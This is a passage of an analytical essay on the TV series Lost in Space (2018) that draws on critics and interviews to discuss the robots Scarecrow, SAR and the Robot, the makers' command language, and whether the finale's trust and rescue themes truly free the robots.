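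In TVmaze's *Ninety-Seven Recap*, Will steps out to reason with the robots as they close in on the children's ship. Their leader is about to strike him when Scarecrow jumps on it and keeps fighting until the children escape. Scarecrow had once lunged at Will when he offered friendship from outside its cage, but Will had since helped to free it and get it healed.

People still struggle to see Scarecrow as more than a threat or a pilot. In the third season, John, Maureen and Don need a robot to operate an alien engine, so they go looking for SAR's remains. They find Scarecrow aboard their ship instead and trap it in a blast door, which makes it hostile. The Robot then links with Scarecrow from light years away, which lets the separated Robinsons talk. Penny hugs her mother through the two robots. Molly Parker told Den of Geek that she played this scene with a man in a gray leotard and an enormous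 false head covered in green dots.

Scarecrow now helps of its own accord and breaks into a robot ship to steal an engine, but SAR has set a trap. Scarecrow is again used as a tool, this time by its own kind. SAR tortures Scarecrow, uses it to show the children that their parents are in danger, and then breaks its neck. The wiki describes the Robot collapsing in sorrow.

Unlike the Robot, Scarecrow never takes a human shape. Estrin told Den of Geek that this was deliberate, because the makers did not want to suggest that a robot must look human to be good. That is a sound reason, and the choice makes Scarecrow a better test of the characters' decency than the Robot, which is easier to love. Inverse notes that the series never explains Scarecrow's connection to Adler, though the wiki describes Scarecrow looking through files about him as if remembering.

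The Stop Button's *Lost in Space (2018) s02e04* makes a more serious complaint. Its critic expected the episode to address how wrong it is to torture an alien, however frightening, but it only showed Adler being "super-sad" about having done it. Later episodes support this complaint in one respect. Adler relents after he sees the Robot mourn a horse and hears it plead for its family, though years of hurting Scarecrow had not stopped him. The show then gives him a speech and a noble death. The same site's *Lost in Space (2018) s02e08* (2022) mocks Will for not understanding why the Robot objects to the torture. This is less fair, since Will objected to the shocks as soon as he learned of them, though he does ask to be taken home soon after apologizing.

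Other reviewers wanted more of this story and less of the scheming around it. Den of Geek's *Lost in Space Season 2 Review (Spoiler-Free)* called what the robots suffer for the colonists' journey "a great anchor" for the season, but found that the power struggles among the humans made it feel like a repeat of the first. The A.V. Club also thought the stolen technology plot made too little progress. Sci-Fi Bulletin found the last episodes more intriguing because they gave the Robot more to do. It also admired Douglas Hodge's "slimy" Hastings, whom The Stop Button considered a stock villain.

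Unlike Adler, Hastings never makes amends. In the third season he is in prison on Alpha Centauri, and because he knows how to raise the colony's defensive shield, he can demand his freedom and his old job in return for his help. Other robots kill him before he gets either, and frame the Robot for it. The Stop Button's *Lost in Space (2018) s03e07* criticizes the show for making the colony's survival depend on the man who enslaved Scarecrow and lied about it. Critics also accused the final season of dropping the subject of that slavery altogether.

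## Freeing the robots from their programming

Early in the third season, the Robot sees meteors fall on the planet where the children are stranded and follows the meteors to a ruined city. Will and Penny go looking for it and find a tunnel that ends in a mechanical door. The footprints there seem identical to the Robot's, but according to CBR, Will notices small differences and decides that something organic left them. The Robot leads them further in, and Will realises that this is where it came from.

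The makers of the robots are extinct. Will finds a mass grave and learns from a skull that they built the robots in their own image, with four arms, two legs and claws (Roffman, 2021, *Everything That Happened in 'Lost in Space' Season 3*). Sharpless told Den of Geek that the writers had always wanted the Robot to bond with Will and reshape its body to resemble his. So when the Robot changed shape in the first episode, it gave up its makers' form for its rescuer's, which viewers could not have known in 2018.

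Will also brings back recordings of the makers' language. The robots' programming forces them to respond to commands in that language, according to /Film's *Lost In Space Season 3 Ending Explained*. Hart (2021) writes in *Story Recap* that Will believes this gives him a way to control them. This goal is at odds with his telling Scarecrow that it didn't belong in a box, but by now SAR is hunting him and he thinks he endangers everyone around him.

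### What SAR did and what it fears

SAR killed the robots' makers. It tells Will this in the sixth episode, "Final Transmission", and Will works out how in the finale, "Trust". An alien engine tears a planet apart if it opens a rift on the surface, and SAR activated one on the makers' home planet.

According to /Film, SAR killed its makers because it had to obey anyone who gave it orders in their language and thought it could be free only if nobody was left who spoke that language. The series doesn't explain how SAR could kill them if it had to obey them. Perhaps the programming makes a robot carry out commands but doesn't restrain it otherwise, in which case SAR needed only a few minutes without orders.

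Then SAR came across one of its own kind protecting a human boy, Will. He didn't know a word of the makers' language, yet as far as SAR could tell, he had reprogrammed a robot. /Film adds that he belonged to the species that had enslaved Scarecrow, which probably made matters worse. A flashback described by Ready Steady Cut (2021) reveals that SAR held the Robot captive in the second season to find out why the Robot's programming had stopped working when it met Will. Once SAR has an answer, it intends to make sure that nobody can reprogram a robot that way again.

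SAR is mistaken about Will, but understandably so. In the first season the Robot did nearly everything Will told it to, including stepping off a cliff, and Will's father, John, assured the colonists that the boy controlled it. SAR has come to the same conclusion and has more reason to be frightened by it.

### Will's argument

Will goes to meet SAR alone. He orders the Robot to stay behind and look after the family, records a farewell message and drives off with music blaring so that SAR will find him. When SAR finds him, Will plays it the sounds from the city. He argues that the robots' makers are gone, so the robots can choose their own future. He also argues that a heart is a form of programming and can change a robot's path, as it changed his friend's.

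In The Review Geek's recap, Will shows SAR the skull. SAR crushes the skull, reveals that it killed the makers itself, and then stabs Will through the heart. Reactor quotes SAR as saying "No masters", Ready Steady Cut has "no heart", and the Lost in Space Wiki has "Kill all masters. Now kill heart." The wiki's version best explains why SAR goes on to treat Will's heart as a device for controlling robots.

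Will plays SAR a recording of its masters' voices, but this doesn't save him. He may have the wrong command, since another recording in the same language holds SAR in place two episodes later. His argument that SAR is free because its masters are dead is also weak, because SAR killed them to become free. SAR dreads being given orders, so it is unlikely to believe an offer of freedom from someone who has just tried to command it.

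The writers wanted Will to get this wrong. In an interview with Screen Rant, Sharpless described a boy who believes that everything is his fault and that only he can fix it, and Sazama hinted that ending the war might not be his job. In a recap for Nerds That Geek, Betancourt called the episode the bravest of the series for leaving Will close to death. Asher-Perrin was tired of watching him try to sacrifice himself at every hint of danger.

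### The murder of Hastings

John blames the Robot and punches it, sobbing, while the family gets Will into a cryogenic pod. Only a hospital on Alpha Centauri can save him, so they go there even though SAR now knows the way. Surgeons there give Will a mechanical heart.

A robot kills Hastings just after he agrees to help raise the colony's shield. John finds the body and suspects the Robot, the only robot known to be on the planet. It had a motive, because Hastings had caged it and drilled into it. It had also spent months secretly throwing away the children's titanium, which shows that it can hide a plan from people who trust it.

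The Stop Button notes that Victor Dhar has to tell John to calm down and think. This reverses their positions from the first season, when Victor wanted to treat the Robot as a criminal and John defended it. Dr. Smith responds better than either man. According to Hart's *Lost in Space season 3, episode 7 recap*, she finds the Robot with its lights red, which has always meant danger, and begs it to let her help.

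Don, Penny and Judy track down the Robot and discover that other robots are already on the planet, draining the power the shield needs. Judy steps in their way to save it. The Robot arrives in time to protect her and opens a water tank over the attackers. Hart takes this as proof that one of SAR's robots killed Hastings.

The rescue alone proves little, because a hostile robot can pretend to be friendly, as SAR did when it posed as the Robot to lure Will to a cave. The presence of other suspects clears the Robot. The episode is therefore a rather easy test of the humans' trust, since John is wrong but never has to decide whether to trust the Robot without evidence. Asher-Perrin asks why John loses all the trust he has built up over two seasons and concludes that the plot needed the tension. John might well turn on the nearest robot after watching one stab his son, but he has known this one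 for a long time.

### Penny rescues Sally

The shield requires Adler's voice, so Maureen raises it by splicing together his old messages. SAR's ship breaks up as it forces its way through, and the wreckage falls among the evacuated children. Will realizes that SAR plans to use an engine on Alpha Centauri as it did on its makers' planet, and asks Penny to keep the engine away from SAR.

Penny and Judy are dragging the engine away when Penny notices a dying robot under the debris. She starts to leave, then goes back and frees it. Its lights turn blue, and she names it Sally. Penny's friend Vijay and the other teenagers dig out more robots, which change sides too. Sally soon leads them in a fight against SAR's remaining force.

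Den of Geek's *Lost in Space Season 3 Ending Explained* calls this the biggest twist of the season because it means the bond between Will and the Robot isn't special. Will draws the same conclusion, saying that he and the Robot "weren't a fluke". In *Lost in Space Season 4 could answer 3 remaining mysteries*, Britt wonders drily whether people could have avoided most of the trouble by being nicer to robots sooner.

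The first season left open the possibility that a robot bonds with whoever puts it back together, whatever that person wants, and the finale does not rule this out. /Film emphasizes that Will freed the Robot in the burning forest without hoping for anything in return, and calls this the altruism that disrupted the Robot's programming. Penny's rescue fits that account, since going back used up time she needed for the engine. But the teenagers who copy her have already seen what happened to Sally, so some of them are presumably hoping for a robot of their own, and their rescues work just as well.

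Asher-Perrin objects that Penny, who feels overshadowed by her family, deserved a moment of her own but got a repeat of Will's. Sharpless had described her to Screen Rant as someone who doesn't know how much she is capable of, and had promised a "huge payoff" for her. The repetition is necessary to the plot because a second case shows that Will's wasn't a fluke, but it also means that Penny's great achievement shows anybody could have done it.

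### The appeal and the command

Penny's success gives Will the idea of winning over all the robots at once. Dr. Smith flies him and the Robot through a rift to the world where the other robots live. This time Will lets the Robot address them, since it is one of them. The Robot scratches pictures into the rock to show how it and Will became friends, how it gained a heart and how Penny did what Will had done. The other robots walk away.

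Asher-Perrin found the scene embarrassing, largely because Dr. Smith watches from the ship and explains each picture aloud. The appeal is still better than Will's because it comes from a robot, reports something that happened, and is made without anyone playing commands. Its weakness is that the audience has no evidence beyond the Robot's own account.

By now Will's new heart is failing. The Robot carries him outside, lays him in a hollow and puts a hand on his chest. "Trust," it tells him. It closes a shell of its own metal around them, and when lightning strikes the shell, Will's heart restarts and the Robot burns to ash. According to IMDb's synopsis, another robot is watching. Soon afterwards the robots come to the ship and give Will a recording of a command in their makers' language.

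Both the Lost in Space Wiki and Looper's *The Ending Of Lost In Space Season 3 Explained* say that the sacrifice won them over. If so, these are the only robots that change without anyone rescuing them. SAR destroyed a planet so that nobody could ever speak to a robot in that language again, and they give a human a piece of it. This is braver than the episode makes it look, because if the command works on SAR, it may well work on them too.

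Sources disagree about what the command does. Collider describes it as a code that frees the robots under SAR, and the wiki says it reprograms them, while /Film says it subdues SAR because SAR still has to obey. The scene fits /Film's version best, though not perfectly. SAR has already switched on the engine when Will lands, and the family and their friends surround SAR, playing the sound from all sides. SAR cannot get past them. The sound seems to confine SAR rather than make it obey, because when Will tells it to turn the engine off, it refuses: "No. Kill, masters. Kill, heart!"

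Will remembers the Robot's last word and switches off the recording. SAR leaps at him and stabs his mechanical heart. The Robot had left a piece of itself there, expecting this attack. Its code enters SAR and takes over its body, which changes into the Robot's familiar shape. The Robot then shuts down the engine and tells Will he is "safe".

Screen Rant points out that earlier in the season the robots revived SAR by putting a piece of its original wiring into a new body, so a few wires can evidently preserve a robot. Den of Geek therefore isn't quite right to complain that viewers had never seen a robot change bodies. However, nothing prepares viewers for one robot overpowering another in this way, and Collider calls it a deus ex machina. The Stop Button's *Lost in Space (2018) s03e08* (2022) calls the ending "an entirely acceptable conclusion".

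### Does trust set the robots free?

/Film interprets the ending to mean that violence and revenge are a prison, and that forgiveness and trust will set you free. Sally's change of sides and the gift of the command support this reading, as does the Robot's treatment of Dr. Smith, in a way. During the attack, she tries to inject the comatose Captain Radic, the one person who can prove her crimes. The Robot catches her, says "Help, Dr. Smith" and holds out its hand for the syringe. She gives up the plan and later hands Radic a written confession. Earlier in the season, as Show Snob (2022) recounts, she and Will had argued about whether people and robots can break their programming. She is the best example for Will's side, and she changes without anybody forcing her.

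SAR is the exception, because the humans pin it down with a recording in its dead masters' language and the Robot then takes over its body. SAR first stabs Will because it believes his heart can take control of robots, and by the second stabbing it can. /Film calls the heart a "hacking device". Screen Rant isn't sure whether the Robot erased SAR or locked it out. If SAR is still in there, it is worse off than Scarecrow was, since Scarecrow could hit back.

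/Film argues that SAR was never free, because killing its masters stopped their orders but left its programming in place. Will's kindness, by contrast, released the Robot from its programming. On this view, the humans don't take away SAR's freedom.

This argument has some merit. SAR spends two seasons chasing a boy because of something its makers did to it, and the Robot can set a trap because it knows that SAR will go for the heart a second time. But SAR refuses a direct order while the command is playing, which is hard to reconcile with its still being a slave to its programming. And even if SAR isn't free, taking over its body doesn't free it. Adler could have made much the same argument about Scarecrow, whose will he didn't think worth considering either.

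Self-defence is a much better justification for stopping SAR, and it doesn't require showing that SAR was a slave. SAR is about to destroy an inhabited planet, Will has already tried to reason with it, and it has just refused a last chance to stop. But this justification gives up part of the lesson. The trust that matters in the last scene is Will's trust in the Robot, which lets him stand still and be stabbed. That trust affects SAR only by luring it in.

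The robots that Penny and her friends rescue may have been reprogrammed rather than freed. The Lost in Space Wiki says that saving a robot makes it friendly and "compelled to listen and protect". Minutes after Penny digs Sally out, Sally charges her former comrades at Penny's request. Like the Robot, she also takes on a more human shape, replacing her makers' image with someone else's. /Film's claim that Will liberated the Robot in the forest is doubtful for the same reason, because the Robot obeyed Will and then Dr. Smith for most of the first season. It didn't clearly refuse Will until it carried Scarecrow away.

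Perhaps rescue only changes whom a robot protects, and freedom comes later, as it did for the Robot. The best evidence is that most of the robots, including Sally, leave after the war, and nobody stops them or asks where they are going. A robot compelled to protect Penny would presumably stay near her. Britt notes that the series never explains how the bonds work, apart from "the power of love and family", so it is hard to say more.

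It is also unclear how SAR's other robots become free. Roffman says only that they break free of their programming once SAR is gone. If they are following a commander, his defeat would be enough to free them. If Collider is right that the command liberates them, the humans change the robots' minds by playing a sound, regardless of whether the robots trust anyone.

### Whose guilt?

Writing a week after the third season's release, Asher-Perrin mainly criticizes it for changing the subject. The second season had suggested that the robots were hostile because of what humans did to Scarecrow. In the third, a species that viewers never meet enslaved the robots, and SAR attacks people because it fears their hearts. Asher-Perrin writes that the series had explored what humanity was willing to do to reach the stars, and that these ideas are "dropped entirely and never brought up again".

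SAR is poorly placed to accuse humans, since it tortured and killed Scarecrow itself and, as Asher-Perrin adds, treats its followers as slaves. Reviewers quote no line in which it mentions what humans did on the Resolute. /Film lists Scarecrow's enslavement among SAR's reasons to fear Will, and argues that humans owed the robots an olive branch after building their colony on stolen technology. It also sees the robots' departure as a reminder that they owe people nothing. This reading is generous because it fills in what the episodes leave out. Adler and Hastings are both dead by the finale, so nobody remains to answer for the 23 voyages. The closest the show comes to amends is that some robots choose to stay and help Maureen and Don build the Solidarity, a replacement for the Resolute.

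The producers explained the season's purpose in interviews around its release, so they weren't replying to Asher-Perrin. Sharpless told Den of Geek that the robots' emancipation from their builders was meant to mirror growing up, joining a family and becoming "the best version of yourself". He said the story had always been an allegory of programming, in which you think you are made a simple way and find out otherwise. Estrin supported Sharpless's claim that he had planned the arc from the start, telling Screen Rant that Sazama and Sharpless would walk in "on day one" with the ending, though he may have meant the first day of work on the season.

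If the producers planned all of it, they didn't make up the ending in a hurry, but the story still changes subject. Their allegory may explain why. A story about growing up needs the robots to outgrow whoever made them, so it had to return to the makers and treat Scarecrow's captors as an episode along the way. But SAR was wronged by having masters in a way that a child isn't wronged by having parents, so slaves and children need freedom for different reasons. By treating the two as one story, the season can make SAR's grievance look like a failure to mature.

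The season blames the robots' makers but leaves them too vague for the blame to be convincing. Den of Geek calls the robots war machines with instructions to protect and preserve a civilisation, while Britt says the series never reveals why anyone built them. Neither quotes any dialogue that states a purpose, so Britt is probably right and Den of Geek is probably supplying its own explanation.

The pandemic may partly explain how thin this is. According to SpoilerTV's mostly admiring review, filming restrictions kept many scenes to two or three characters, which rushed some storylines and tightened others. Asher-Perrin also suspected that the conditions had hurt the season. The Stop Button's *Lost in Space (2018) s03e02* describes the second episode, in which Will and Penny first enter the makers' city, as already in a hurry to wrap up the show.
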